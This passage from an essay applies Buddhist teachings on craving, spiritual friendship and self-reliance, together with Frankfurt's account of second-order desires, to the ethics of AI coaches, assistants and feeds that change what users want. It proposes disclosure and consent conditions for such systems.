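So verse 165 would be false if it meant that nobody can weaken another person's urge to drink. A Buddhist can reply that the verse concerns *taṇhā*, not the clinical urge that the researchers measured. This reply is fair, but without an agreed measure of *taṇhā*, no trial of this kind could provide evidence against the claim. A designer who only wants users to have fewer urges may also see no reason to care about the claim.

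Judging by the texts above, Buddhists would find this kind of treatment incomplete. A man who wants less beer because of an injection has learned nothing about why he wanted it. He may want other things less too. Among the 13 smokers in the 2025 trial, those on semaglutide cut down faster, and participants on the drug lost about 5 per cent of their weight. But, as with a nicotine patch, there is no reason to think that he will care less about being admired, or that the craving will stay away once the injections stop. In the Dhammapada the Buddha urges monks to cut down the whole forest of desire, including the undergrowth, and semaglutide falls short of that standard because it weakens only some desires.

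Buddhists can accept this argument without disapproving of the drug. Avoiding drunkenness is one of the five precepts for lay people, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and the Buddha's advice to the accountant puts good conduct and moderate eating long before deep meditation. A drinker with fewer urges might find it easier to sit still and observe the ones he has, which would make the drug a useful condition in the argument's terms.

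### Reliance on another's power

Buddhists disagree about whether liberation is one's own work, and the traditions differ partly over where the Buddha is now. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Theravāda Buddhists hold that a Buddha passes into Nirvana at death, leaving his followers with his teaching. Mahāyāna Buddhists tend to hold that Buddhas go on appearing in the world to help others, so followers can rely on them.

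Pure Land Buddhists, who are numerous in East Asia, rely on Amitābha (Amida in Japanese). In their main scripture, he vows before becoming a Buddha that people who trust him and call him to mind even ten times will be reborn in his land, where awakening is assured. This belief fits the argument from insight fairly well, since the Pure Land offers extremely good conditions for awakening. But Shinran, who founded the largest Japanese Pure Land school in the thirteenth century, went much further. After twenty years of monastic practice, he concluded that he could not free himself. He contrasted self-power with other-power and taught that even a person's trust in Amida is Amida's gift.

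Shinran's view raises a serious objection to self-reliance. If the deepest ignorance is belief in a self, then a person who tries to purify himself by his own efforts may strengthen the belief he needs to lose. He may come to cling to his progress and take pride in it. Defenders of effort can answer that the Buddha's training includes learning to let go of that pride, but they cannot deny the danger.

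Tibetan Buddhists take a position in between. In several lineages a student visualises the teacher, prays to him and receives his blessing, and many teachers say that without this devotion the student will not recognise the nature of his own mind. But the student still has to recognise it himself, and he has often completed 100,000 prostrations and other preparations before anyone expects him to.

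Geshe Lodoe Sangpo, a Tibetan monk who teaches science to other monastics, thinks AI can supply information and resources, but that inner growth has to come from practice and from facing challenges. He therefore thinks a system that removes every difficulty can do harm. In *Lessons from Buddhist ethics for AI* (2026), an interview with Caroline Green of the University of Oxford, he repeats a comparison from a conversation that morning. If you send a robot to the gym in your place, it can lift a great deal and earn you a high score, but your own muscles will waste away. The comparison doesn't settle the question, because some drugs build muscle even in people who don't train.

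Other-power does little to justify a craving-reducing AI. In Pure Land belief, Amida can save people because of a vow he fulfilled over aeons, and no company can claim anything similar for its chatbot. Tibetan manuals also advise students to examine a teacher closely, for years if necessary, before accepting his guidance. Still, enough Buddhists dissent from self-reliance that nobody should present it as the view of Buddhists in general.

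### The coach, the assistant and the feed

For those who accept self-reliance, some kinds of influence are useless for ending craving. A chatbot can't free a user by assuring her that she has let go, or by persuading her to repeat, on its authority, that possessions are impermanent. A quit-smoking app's progress chart could mislead a smoker in a similar way. Sixty days without a cigarette are good for his lungs, but they aren't evidence that he understands his craving any better.

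Most of what the coach does is permissible, since it resembles giving directions to Rājagaha. If it suggests that the smoker watch an urge rise and fade without acting on it, he may learn something that applies to more than tobacco, though whether such exercises reduce craving is a question for the app trials. If it offers him a game until the urge passes, he will probably learn less, but the distraction may still keep him from smoking a cigarette. The Buddha told his monks not to depend on him, and by the same reasoning the coach would become harmful if it made the smoker so dependent that he could not face an urge without his phone.

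The feed that secretly ranks tempting posts lower is a less clear case. The Buddha sent monks to forests and caves, where there was less to tempt them, so quieter surroundings are a legitimate help. But the monks knew why they were going and had already practised guarding their senses among ordinary temptations. The feed's user gets quieter surroundings without this preparation, and she may conclude that she has become less interested in trainers or gambling when she has only seen fewer posts about them. Insight into craving depends on noticing what makes it come and go, and the secret ranking hides one of the causes. The feed's makers could remove much of this harm by telling users about the ranking and letting them switch it off.

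The assistant asks the woman choosing a phone what she hopes it will change, and the Buddha might have asked her the same thing. He questioned the Kālāmas in much the same way. His questions were hardly neutral, since the Kālāmas gave the expected answer every time, but they had come to him with their doubts and could tell where he was leading them. The assistant's makers hide its purpose from the woman, whereas the Buddha said he did not teach with a "closed fist", meaning that he held nothing back from his students. Once her desire for gadgets has faded, she has no way of learning how it happened, and she may be no better prepared for the next craving.

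If the makers told her about the aim, most of this objection would disappear. The assistant would be offering conditions for insight, which she could use as she chose. She would still not have asked for help with her desires. Whether that matters is a moral question, and nobody can settle it by explaining what causes craving to end.

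## The spiritual friend as a model for an AI guide

Even if nobody can end another person's craving, a helper can still be a good companion to someone trying to end his own. The Pali word for such a companion is *kalyāṇamitta*, which translators render as "spiritual friend" or "admirable friend". Early Buddhist texts describe how this friend behaves and how a student should check him before trusting him, and a designer could turn much of this into requirements for an AI guide.

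### What the friend does

The best-known text on spiritual friendship seems to contradict the Dhammapada's verses on self-reliance. In *Half (of the Holy Life)*, a discourse from the Saṃyutta Nikāya, Ānanda says that having admirable friends is half of the holy life, and the Buddha corrects him, saying it is the whole. According to the traditional commentary, Ānanda had counted a monk's own effort as the other half.

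The Buddha explains that a monk with admirable friends "can be expected to develop" the eightfold path, so the monk still has to develop it himself. In a passage in Access to Insight's *Admirable friendship*, he also says that no other external factor compares with friendship, which leaves open whether internal factors do. A friend seems to be the reason the student makes any effort at all, rather than a partner who takes on half of it. The Buddha offers himself as the example, since people have gained release from birth, ageing and death by depending on him as a friend.

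Two short discourses in the Aṅguttara Nikāya, another collection in the canon, list the friend's qualities. In Access to Insight's *Mitta Sutta*, the friend gives what is hard to give and endures what is hard to endure. He tells you his secrets, keeps yours, and doesn't abandon you in misfortune or look down on you when you are poor. In Bodhi's translation of the next discourse, dhamma.gift's *A Friend (2)*, he is agreeable and respected, gives deep talks, patiently endures being spoken to and never urges anyone to do wrong. He is also "a speaker", which Bodhi takes to mean that he gives good advice. In the blunter translation in Pure Dhamma's *AN 7.37 A Friend (2nd)*, such friends "admonish you and they accept admonishment".

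The Buddha adds that a monk should stay close to this friend even if the friend sends him away. A company that designs its app to bring users back has little reason to build a guide that sends them away.

In *To Dīghajāṇu*, the Buddha describes how friends change a person. Dīghajāṇu, a layman, says that he and people like him enjoy sensual pleasures, live with spouses and children, wear sandalwood and handle gold. He asks how such people can be happy in this life and in lives to come. For this life, the Buddha recommends working skillfully, protecting honest earnings, spending in proportion to income, and having admirable friends, without asking him to give anything up. Admirable friendship involves talking with people who are strong in conviction, virtue, generosity or discernment, and emulating each quality in those who have it.

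The Buddha's advice to Dīghajāṇu on money warns against stinginess as well as extravagance. If a man lives grandly on a small income, neighbours will say he devours his wealth like someone who shakes more fruit off a tree than he can eat. If a rich man lives miserably, they will say he will die of starvation. The Buddha discusses the insight that ends suffering only when he turns to future lives, which Dīghajāṇu had also asked about.

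### Testing the teacher

Students have duties too. In Pure Dhamma's *MN 47 The Inquirer*, the Buddha tells monks who cannot read minds how to check whether he is awakened. They should watch and listen for anything corrupt in his conduct. They should find out how long he has been free of it, whether fame has spoiled him, and whether he avoids sensual pleasures out of fear or because his greed has ended. Then they should question him directly, and finally hear his teaching and see for themselves whether it is true.

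Anālayo (2010), in *The Scope of Free Inquiry*, argues that this discourse deserves to be called the Buddhist charter for free inquiry even more than the discourse to the Kālāmas does, because it allows a prospective disciple to investigate the founder himself. He also compares it with a Chinese version, in which the student asks whether the teacher practises consistently, not how long ago he reached his attainment.

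Access to Insight's *Canki Sutta* begins with a similar test. A householder observes a monk for signs of greed, aversion and delusion, any of which might lead the monk to claim knowledge he lacks or urge someone into lasting harm. If he finds none, he trusts the monk, visits him, listens, remembers what he hears, thinks through its meaning and comes to agree with it. Only then does "desire" (*chanda*) arise. So the Buddha expected a good teacher to change what students want, but only after they had thought about the teaching for themselves. The woman whose wish for gadgets fades while she chats with the assistant has had no such chance to think, because nobody has suggested to her that she would be better off wanting less.

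The test is limited because a teacher's good conduct does not guarantee that the teaching is true, as the Secular Buddhist Association's *Cankī on Preserving Truth* points out. Likewise, a polite chatbot can be wrong. Nikki Mirghafori, a Buddhist teacher and AI scientist interviewed in *What AI Means for Buddhism* (Nervig, 2024), noticed that Google's chatbot LaMDA had described enlightenment as a state that people leave to help others and then re-enter. She called this a major misunderstanding, but most beginners would have missed it.

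An AI guide is easier to test than a person in one respect, because testers can provoke it as often as they like. Jiryu Rutschman-Byler, the abbot of Green Gulch Zen Center in California, built a chatbot that imitated the centre's late founder, Shunryu Suzuki. Nervig reports that a computational linguist in the community baited it into saying "vile and egregious" things, and that the abbot took it offline. He later relaunched it as Roshi Bot, which does not claim to be Suzuki.

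A good record counts for less with a chatbot, though, because its makers can replace the underlying model at any time. BuddhaBot-Plus, a Japanese system, used ChatGPT-4 when its developers announced it and o1-mini by the time it launched in Bhutan, according to Kyoto University's *BuddhaBot, Buddhist dialogue AI, marks its first overseas release* (2025). Questioning a chatbot is also less informative than questioning a monk, because its makers can decide what it will say about its aims. Users would need to see its instructions, or hear from someone independent who has seen them.

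### A checklist for an AI guide

These texts suggest five requirements.

- The guide is open about its aim. A friend tells you his secrets, and the secret that matters most in a chatbot is what its makers want it to encourage.
- It fits its counsel to what the person asked, as the Buddha did with Dīghajāṇu.
- It says unwelcome things when they are true and useful.
- It is open to examination. According to Thanissaro's chapter *Cross-questioning*, the Buddha's method let students question the teacher as well as the other way round. With an AI system, outside testers need the same freedom.
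- It makes itself less needed as time goes on.

The friendship texts give the least support to the requirement that a guide make itself less needed, because if friendship is the whole of the holy life, a monk has no reason to outgrow it. This requirement comes mainly from the self-reliance texts, and it matters more when the guide is a product whose maker profits from dependence. The Buddha did not always meet the requirement of openness, since he promised Nanda nymphs without telling him the purpose of the promise.

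### Existing chatbots and robots

Seiji Kumagai, a temple abbot and professor of Buddhist studies at Kyoto University, developed BuddhaBot with the start-up Teraverse. The 2021 version did not generate text, according to Foreign Press Center Japan's *Launch of BuddhaBot (Buddhist Dialogue AI) for Buddhist Communities Overseas Use* (2025), but its 2023 successor, BuddhaBot-Plus, does. The Japan Times (2025) reported that 100 to 200 monks in Bhutan would try the English version. All the country's monks are to have access by March 2027 at the earliest, and Bhutan will consider opening it to ordinary citizens.

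A Bhutanese monastic official, Choten Dorji, asked BuddhaBot how to stop feeling jealous of others. According to Kyodo, it answered that jealousy ultimately causes suffering and recommended the teachings of the Dhammapada, purification of mind and compassion. Dorji was impressed and said that BuddhaBot "is truthful and never lies". The answer is orthodox but would suit any jealous person, whereas a friend would probably have asked Dorji whom he envied. His confidence is also a problem, because someone who is sure that a program never lies will see no need to examine it.

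In February 2026, Kumagai put the software into a small humanoid robot, Buddharoid. According to The Straits Times' *AI robot monk in Japan helps answer humans' sensitive questions*, a journalist told the robot that he worried too much, and it suggested calming the mind and letting go of the thought itself. The university expects such robots to assist with some priestly rituals or take them over.

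Lim Kooi Fong, who created the chatbot NORBU in Malaysia, conceived it as a spiritual friend. In the Handful of Leaves interview *How reliable is Norbu the Chatbot?* (2025), he says his team drew on more than 3,000 Buddhist sources and trained it to speak with kindness and patience. But he calls human teachers irreplaceable and wants users to consult one about personal crises, ethical dilemmas, advanced meditation and persistent obstacles in practice, presumably including recurring cravings. This is a good rule for an AI guide, which shouldn't make people depend on it.

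Two other features of NORBU fit the spiritual friend model less well. Users rate its answers as helpful or unhelpful, and the team retunes it in response to unhelpful ratings, which could gradually remove unwelcome truths. It also stores every conversation, which is useful for correcting errors but hard to reconcile with a friend's duty to keep secrets.

A temple in China developed the robot monk Xian'er to attract visitors and modernise Buddhism's image. Travagnin (2026) reports in *Should Buddhists Understand AI as "Upāya" or "Kalyāṇamitra"?* that several young practitioners have since talked and even practised with it, and that it has become a kind of spiritual friend to them.

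The guru chatbots in AP's *Need spiritual guidance?* (2026) mostly come from outside Buddhism. The Indian guru Sadhguru has an app that uses his teachings to answer questions, and Deepak Chopra, a self-help author, offers "Digital Deepak". On Vikas Sahu's free GitaGPT, avatars of the Hindu god Krishna give advice. Sahu trusts it because it draws on the Bhagavad Gita, and asks how Krishna could mislead anyone. But a language model writes Krishna's answers, and Liz Bucar, a professor of religion, doubts that a sacred text means much without a community to interpret it.

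Some users have good reasons to prefer a chatbot. After Kripa Vaidyanathan's niece died in a car crash, a prominent guru told the niece's grieving mother that the death was the work of karma and an opportunity to connect with her inner nature. Vaidyanathan called the remark cruel, and the guru clearly failed to suit his advice to his listener. The family found it easier to get peace of mind from ChatGPT, which did not judge them. However, Noreen Herzfeld, a theology professor, told AP that chatbots can agree too readily, and that people who want to grow need a teacher who can challenge them.

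### Whether an AI can be a spiritual friend

Travagnin asks whether Buddhists should regard AI as skilful means or as a spiritual friend. Friendship is the safer standard for designers, even if no machine can fully meet it, because a friend has to be open. In the stories of Nanda and the burning house, the skilful device works because the person does not know what it is for, so anyone who classes a craving-reducing chatbot as skilful means can use those stories to excuse concealment. Study Buddhism's *Artificial Intelligence and Spiritual Mentorship in Buddhism and Islam* nevertheless accepts AI only as skilful means, which sounds like the more modest option.

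Some writers think a machine can be a spiritual friend. Travagnin cites the roboticist Masahiro Mori, who holds that Buddha-nature, roughly the capacity for awakening, pervades everything, including AI. Even if he is right, this doesn't qualify AI as a spiritual friend, because every human being would also have Buddha-nature, including the evil people the Buddha warned Dīghajāṇu not to befriend. A spiritual friend must already have developed good qualities. Travagnin also cites Robert Geraci's argument that "spiritual robots" could replace human guides insofar as people imagine them as purified of humanness. People may well imagine this, but the householder in the Canki Sutta checks for greed instead of imagining its absence. And even a chatbot with no greed of its own can serve a greedy company.

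The main objection is that a system that does not practise cannot set an example. Study Buddhism argues that AI neither meditates nor struggles with attachment, and that a teacher's life shows students what the teaching looks like in practice. The advice to Dīghajāṇu supports this, since he is told to learn by emulating others. So does the Canki Sutta, in which the Buddha compares brahmins to a row of blind men, each holding on to the one in front, because they repeat hymns without knowing whether the hymns are true.

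Defenders of AI guides can reply that most Buddhists know the Buddha, their greatest spiritual friend, only through texts, so people can depend on a teacher without observing his daily life. This shows that a written record can guide people, but Buddhists believe this record describes someone who had ended his own craving. A chatbot that quotes it accurately passes on the Buddha's example without adding one of its own. The chatbot may be patient late at night, but it doesn't get tired, so people can't learn from it how a tired person stays patient.

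As the objection says, an AI therefore seems unable to set the example that a spiritual friend does, but it seems able to do some of a friend's other work. Giving advice, disagreeing and keeping a confidence don't require having overcome craving, and a chatbot can direct people to others who have made some progress in overcoming it.

### A user who can't stop shopping

Suppose the woman who asked about phones writes to the assistant again. She has spent £400 on clothes this month. She says they are only little treats, but she can't stop shopping.

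The assistant might reply: "It takes courage to share that, and you deserve your treats. But possessions never satisfy us for long. Breathe, let go of the wish to buy, and message me whenever it comes back. I'm always here."

This is kind, and its remark about possessions is good Buddhist doctrine, but it fails the checklist. It hides the makers' aim of reducing craving, asks nothing about her situation and agrees that the clothes are treats. It also encourages her to replace one late-night habit with another.

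A better reply would be: "My makers want me to encourage people to want less. You can switch that off, and I'll still help. I don't think £400 counts as little treats if it leaves you short. Does it leave you short, or is the trouble that you buy things after deciding not to? If it's the money, we can compare your income with your spending and see what you can still return. Do you know someone who is sensible about spending and easy to talk to? If you're getting into debt, or can't stop however hard you try, a debt adviser or a doctor can do more than I can."

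The budget and the sensible acquaintance both come from the advice to Dīghajāṇu, and the acquaintance can set an example, which the assistant can't. If the user says that only the money worries her, the assistant should keep to the budget and leave her love of clothes alone. An outside tester would also need to confirm that the switch works.

A single reply can't show whether the assistant is making itself less needed. Its makers would have to find out, months later, whether the user was deciding about purchases without it or had just moved to another app. Many companies would treat the user's falling use as a failure, so the makers would need a different measure of success.

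## The case for changing desires only at the user's request

Several AI researchers think a system should change what a person wants only if that person wants it changed. The Buddha showed similar restraint when Dīghajāṇu asked how a man with a family and gold could be happy, and did not tell him to give up either. Under this rule, a system could help a smoker who wishes he didn't want cigarettes, but it would have to leave a contented smoker alone. Neither case would be paternalistic by Dworkin's definition, because the first smoker has consented and the system doesn't interfere with the second.

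Many people with strong cravings ask for help, though defenders of steering doubt that they ever will. All 108 participants in the Copenhagen semaglutide trial were seeking treatment for their drinking. They wanted alcohol and also wanted to stop wanting it, and the request rule depends on people being able to have both desires at once.

### The walk to the park

A brahman called Uṇṇābha thought that the wish to be free of desire defeats itself. If he was right, this poses a problem for the rule that an AI should change desires only at the user's request, because anyone who asked for help with craving would only be adding another craving.

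In *To Uṇṇābha the Brahman*, a discourse from the Saṃyutta Nikāya, the brahman Uṇṇābha asks Ānanda what the Buddha's followers are trying to achieve. Ānanda says they aim to abandon desire by developing four kinds of concentration, founded on desire, persistence, intent and discrimination. Uṇṇābha objects that this path would have no end, because nobody can abandon desire by means of desire.

When Ānanda asks, Uṇṇābha agrees that he had a desire to come to the park and that it faded once he arrived. Ānanda says that an arahant's desire to become an arahant fades in the same way. The Pali text of *Linked Discourses 51.15* uses one word, *chanda*, for both the desire the monk gives up and the desire he uses to give it up, so Ānanda's argument doesn't depend on switching terms.

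David Webster's *The Philosophy of Desire in the Buddhist Pali Canon* (2005) recounts much the same dispute among modern philosophers in the journal *Philosophy East and West*. A. L. Herman argued that a person who desires to stop desiring has merely replaced one desire with another. Wayne Alt replied that satisfying any desire eliminates it, including the desire to stop desiring. John Visvader thought Alt's answer naive, because a person can get rid of any number of particular desires and still have the "desiring mind" that produced them.

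Visvader's objection works against Ānanda's example of the park. A man who reaches the park stops wanting to get there, but he will soon want lunch. The example shows that a desire can end by being satisfied. To show that no further craving will follow, Ānanda also needs the Buddhist claim that an arahant has ended the ignorance from which craving arises. The coach that helps a smoker to quit doesn't need that claim, because the smoker's wish to lose his craving for cigarettes will end when the craving does, even if he goes on to want other things.

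### Wholesome desire and craving

Many Buddhist teachers answer Uṇṇābha by distinguishing two kinds of desire. Right effort, one of the eight parts of the path, requires some desire. A passage quoted in *Desire To End Desire* (2021) describes a monk who "generates desire" to abandon unskilful qualities and develop skilful ones. *The Discourse to Uṇṇābha (of Kosambī)* (Tan, 2004) quotes Damien Keown's view that Buddhists seek to end only desires distorted by ignorance.

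P. A. Payutto, a Thai scholar-monk, distinguishes craving from wholesome desire in *The Buddhist Teachings on Desire*, a chapter of his book *Buddhadhamma*. Craving (*taṇhā*) is the desire to acquire and consume things, or to exist or not exist in a particular way. Wholesome desire (*chanda*) is the desire for things to reach a good and complete state. In Payutto's example, Sarah sweeps a dirty floor because she wants the house to be clean, while Harry sweeps it because his mother has promised him sweets. Sarah enjoys the sweeping as well as the clean floor. Harry does the job badly and would stop at once if he could get the sweets without it. Ajahn Jayasāro, in *Skilful Desires*, likewise traces craving to ignorance and wholesome desire to wisdom.

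A man who asks to care less about status because it makes him neglect his children is like Sarah. If he asks because detached people impress his colleagues, he is like Harry, and an app that only made him look detached would satisfy him.

The canon does not always keep to this contrast. Payutto acknowledges that it also uses *chanda* for sensual desire, the first of five hindrances to meditation, and that in one discourse *chanda*, which there covers a man's love for his wife and children, is the root of suffering. To account for these uses, he follows the commentaries, which divide *chanda* into craving, the wish to act, and the desire for what is good. The sharp opposition between *chanda* and *taṇhā* therefore owes much to later commentators and to modern teachers like him. Nyanamoli, the monk who answers questions in *Desire To End Desire*, says more cautiously that *chanda* can be wholesome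 or unwholesome.

Craving can even do some good. In dhamma.gift's *The Bhikkhunī*, a discourse from the Aṅguttara Nikāya, a nun sends word to Ānanda that she is gravely ill and would like him to visit. She covers her head and lies down when she sees him coming. Ānanda tells her that the body comes from food, craving, conceit and sex, and that people can use the first three to abandon them. For example, a monk hears that another monk has become liberated and wonders when he will be too, and some time later, "in dependence upon craving, he abandons craving." Conceit can help in a similar way, because the monk may think that he can do what the other man did. Sex has no such use, and monks and nuns must give it up. The nun then gets out of bed and confesses that she has behaved foolishly.

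According to the commentary cited in *The Discourse to a Nun (on Craving)* (Tan, 2005), the nun sent for Ānanda because she was in love with him, and he had noticed. The commentary also explains that a monk uses his present craving for arahantship to abandon his earlier craving. So a request for help need not come from a pure motive, and even a man who starts out like Harry might end up better off.

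The discourse does not support the request rule, though, because the nun had asked Ānanda to visit, not to change her desire, and he set about changing it. He had some excuse, since her vow of celibacy let him appeal to an aim she had already adopted in public, and he made his case to her openly. The assistant has no such vow to appeal to when the woman asks it about phones.

### Frankfurt's unwilling addict

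The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known modern account of such conflicts in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as wanting a cigarette. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want cigarettes. Frankfurt was most interested in a kind of second-order desire he called a second-order volition, which is wanting a certain desire to be the one that moves you to act.

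Wanting to have a desire is different from wanting to act on it. Harry Frankfurt gave the example of a doctor who treats drug addicts and would like to feel their desire for the drug, so as to understand them better, but doesn't want it to make him take the drug. Similarly, a smoker may not mind feeling an urge as long as he doesn't act on it. An AI coach that tried to remove the urge would be trying to change something he may not want changed.

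Frankfurt compared three addicts.

- The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the second desire to win. When he takes the drug anyway, he feels that a force other than his own will has moved him.
- The willing addict is happy with his addiction, and if his craving started to fade he would try to restore it.
- The wanton addict has no view about which of his desires should move him.

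Under the request rule, the system may help the unwilling addict if he asks, but weakening the willing addict's craving would go against both his desire for the drug and his desire to keep wanting it.

In both the Buddhist scheme and Frankfurt's, the unwilling addict's wish to be free of his craving deserves support, although the craving is often stronger. But Frankfurt sorted desires by what they are about, whereas the Buddhist teachers sort them by their quality and source. The wish to feed a hungry neighbour is wholesome but first-order. A wish to have no appetite, so that others will admire one's thinness, is second-order, and Buddhists would call it craving for being. A second-order desire can also be cruel, as when a man wishes he felt less pity for his tenants.

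The schemes also differ about the willing addict. Frankfurt thought this addict takes the drug freely because he endorses his desire for it. A Buddhist would say that he still suffers from craving and that his attachment to being an addict adds to his suffering. Frankfurt held that identifying with a desire makes it more fully one's own, whereas for Payutto, craving comes with a sense of an owner who has to be satisfied, and wholesome desire needs no owner.

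The philosopher Gary Watson later asked why second-order desires should have any special authority, since they are only more desires. Buddhists answer that the wish to be free of craving should take priority because it comes from wisdom. But if an AI system may act only on wise requests, somebody has to decide which requests are wise, and that person will have much of the power that the request rule was supposed to take away. A defender of the rule therefore needs to keep any test of a request's quality narrow.

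### Meta-preferences and recommenders

AI researchers usually call second-order desires *meta-preferences*. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, argue that any ethical account of preference change needs them. They add *preference-change preferences*, which are preferences about how one's preferences form. A gambler might want to lose interest in betting by talking it over with a chatbot, yet object to a feed that caused the same change by hiding posts about betting.

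Franklin and colleagues distinguish permissible preference change from manipulation. They cite the philosopher Ben Colburn, who holds that hidden influence violates autonomy because people cannot correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. On this account, learning and deliberately working on one's character are acceptable, but inducing an addiction is not. They also cite a formal result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing that nobody can infer both an agent's preferences and its degree of rationality from behaviour without making normative assumptions. A woman who buys clothes at midnight may love clothes, or she may wish she could stop. Her purchases are the same in either case, so a system would need to ask her which is true.

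Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, apply the idea to feeds. A recommender that tries to learn what people like often changes their tastes in the process, and it can improve its predictions by making its users more predictable. One earlier proposal penalises "unnatural" changes, meaning those that random recommendations would not cause. Ashton and Franklin object that users welcome some changes. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that avoided influencing his tastes would leave him with his dislike.

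They also describe guilty pleasures, which are things a person likes but wishes he didn't, and point out that someone with a guilty pleasure doesn't necessarily want to lose it. People often say they shouldn't buy another pair of shoes without wanting to lose the desire for them. If the assistant took every such remark as a request, it would try to change the desires of many people who hadn't asked it to.

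Their solution is *preference-change consent*. If a recommender could predict how an item would change a user's preferences, it could get the user's consent before showing it. They compare this to film classification, but admit that a classification warns viewers about a film's content and not about its effect on them. No recommender can yet reliably predict that effect for each post. Asking before every post would also drive most users away. Users could more plausibly consent once, when they choose whether to see fewer posts about gambling.

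### Consent to guidance

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to AI systems in general. It argues that AI should support human flourishing as well as avoid harm, and that users should decide what flourishing means. Ruben Laukkonen also led the work on contemplative prompts, and his co-authors on this paper include people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

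They contrast *consented guidance*, in which a user permits a system to help her act more in keeping with her higher-order goals, with *technocratic imposition*, in which someone else defines or enforces those goals for her. People who want a system that only follows instructions could have one. They compare the user to a client who hires a lawyer or doctor for superior knowledge but keeps the final choice, an arrangement they call "scaffolded autonomy".

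The assistant fails this test because its maker chose the goal of wanting less, while the coach passes. Other cases are harder. A person who authorises a system to help with her actions hasn't necessarily authorised it to change her desires. She might want help staying within her budget and still want to love clothes. A lawyer's mandate seems similarly limited, since a client who hires him to sell a house doesn't expect him to talk her out of owning property.

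Laukkonen and colleagues also say that standards suited to a system's role may sometimes override preferences. This seems reasonable when a user asks for help hurting someone. But if the standards included a view about how much people should want, the system would still be imposing that view on users. Laukkonen and colleagues list how users can meaningfully consent among the questions that researchers have neglected.

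### Requests that should give a system pause

Suppose the woman who can't stop shopping writes to the assistant at two in the morning. She says she disgusts herself and asks it to make her stop wanting anything. She may mean this wholeheartedly, so Frankfurt's scheme gives no reason to refuse her.

In the Buddhist scheme, a woman's request that an AI reduce her craving for clothes may itself be craving for non-being, which the Buddha says people must also give up in the *Taṇhā Suttaṃ*, a discourse translated by Hare. Payutto writes that someone who finds a situation unendurable may come to desire a form of self-annihilation. According to Webster, a canonical list of kinds of greed includes craving for non-being. This fits his view that aversion is desire in reverse, pushing something away instead of pulling it closer. If the woman stops craving clothes only because she hates the person who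 bought them, she has replaced desire with aversion.

The assistant can't refuse everyone who is unhappy with themselves, because the unwilling addict hates his addiction too. Webster discusses *saṃvega*, a sense of urgency about becoming free that is valued in the texts, and compares it to putting a wet tea towel over a burning chip pan, quickly but without panicking. He also quotes the canon's definition of right resolve as renunciation without ill will or harm. So the assistant could ask what would be better if the craving went. The addict would probably mention his health or his children. If the woman can say only that there would be less of her, the assistant should leave her desires alone, talk with her about her distress and help her reach a doctor or crisis line. Declining her request is very mild paternalism, if it is paternalism at all, because she can ask again when she feels better.

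In another case, the assistant has spent months asking the woman what she hopes each new phone will change, and eventually she asks it to help her want fewer gadgets. Ashton and Franklin admit that under their solution, a recommender could still change a user's meta-preferences and then change the preferences with apparent permission. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but say nobody yet knows how easy they are to change. Asking the woman whether she endorses her new meta-preference wouldn't help much, because the assistant could have influenced her answer too.

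Rejecting every wish that has an outside cause would be too strict. The monk in Ānanda's example starts wanting liberation because he hears that somebody else has achieved it, and people often give up smoking because a friend has nagged them. In both cases, though, the person knows what influenced him. The assistant should therefore tell the woman that its makers wanted her to want less, show her the conversations in which it encouraged this, and give her time to reconsider. If she still wants help, it can reasonably go ahead. An honest maker would also not count such requests as evidence that users had wanted the service all along.

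A third user enjoys betting on football, sometimes regrets it, and has never decided whether he wants to lose interest in it. Franklin and colleagues note that people often resolve conflicts among their preferences inconsistently, depending on their circumstances and on how someone presents the issue. He may say yes when asked in his feed whether he wants to be free of gambling, but no when asked whether he wants fewer football posts. Asking is meant to find out what he already wants, but in this case the question would produce his view.

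The request rule forbids the feed to choose for him, so it should offer both options in plain words and change nothing until he decides. Defenders of steering can fairly complain that an ordinary feed is meanwhile making him want to bet more. The request rule forbids that influence too, because he never asked to become keener on gambling. The feed could show him posts by date until he makes up his mind. That order will still influence him a little, as the order of the food does in Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria, but nobody will have chosen it to change what he wants.

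### What a valid request needs

Together, the schemes and the hard cases suggest six conditions.

1. **The person makes the request in words.** The system doesn't infer it from behaviour or from a passing remark about guilt.
2. **The request names the desire and the change.** A man who asks for help with smoking has not asked for help with drinking, and he may want to resist an urge without losing it.
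3. **The person accepts the method.** The system explains what it will do and what else might change, so far as anyone knows.
4. **The person wants something better, and not simply to be rid of himself.** If he asks in despair, the system waits and asks again.
5. **The system discloses its own part in the wish.** It also says what its makers stand to gain.
6. **The wish is strong enough to justify the change.** Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order preference. Someone who vaguely feels that he ought to like football less, and who loves it, should probably keep it.

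He should also be able to withdraw the request, unless he has deliberately bound himself in advance, which raises problems of its own.

The coach can easily meet all six conditions. The assistant fails the first as soon as it tries to change a desire that nobody has mentioned. The feed could meet them if it offered a clearly labelled setting for each kind of post, though many users would switch the setting on without reading the label. A valid request should lapse once the system has fulfilled it, as Uṇṇābha's desire to reach the park did when he arrived. If the smoker has stopped wanting cigarettes, the coach no longer has permission to change his desires, and it should tell him so before it suggests anything about his drinking.

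## The case against making non-attachment a goal for users

Developers whose AI system waits for a request may still hope that users will ask for help wanting less. Some people think that developers of a system for the general public should not hope for this. On their view, the system can help a user who wants to care less about status, just as it can help him with his tax return, but it should not count his wanting less as a better result than his wanting more. Some of the support for this view comes from Buddhist texts, in which the Buddha does not expect everyone to live like a monk.

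### What the Buddha taught householders

Early Buddhists distinguished householders, who marry, work and own property, from monks and nuns, who have given these things up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, monastic vows rule out all sexual activity and regulate etiquette in detail. The five precepts for lay people forbid only killing, stealing, lying, sexual misconduct and getting drunk, so a lay person can want a bigger house without breaking them.

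Kelly (2011), in *The Buddha's Teachings to Lay People*, counts 337 discourses addressed directly to lay people in the parts of the Pali canon he surveyed. In one of them, the people of Bamboo Gate tell the Buddha that they wish for homes crowded with children, sandalwood, gold and silver, and heaven when they die, and they ask for a teaching that will help them get these things. He advises them on how to treat other people and does not tell them to stop wishing.

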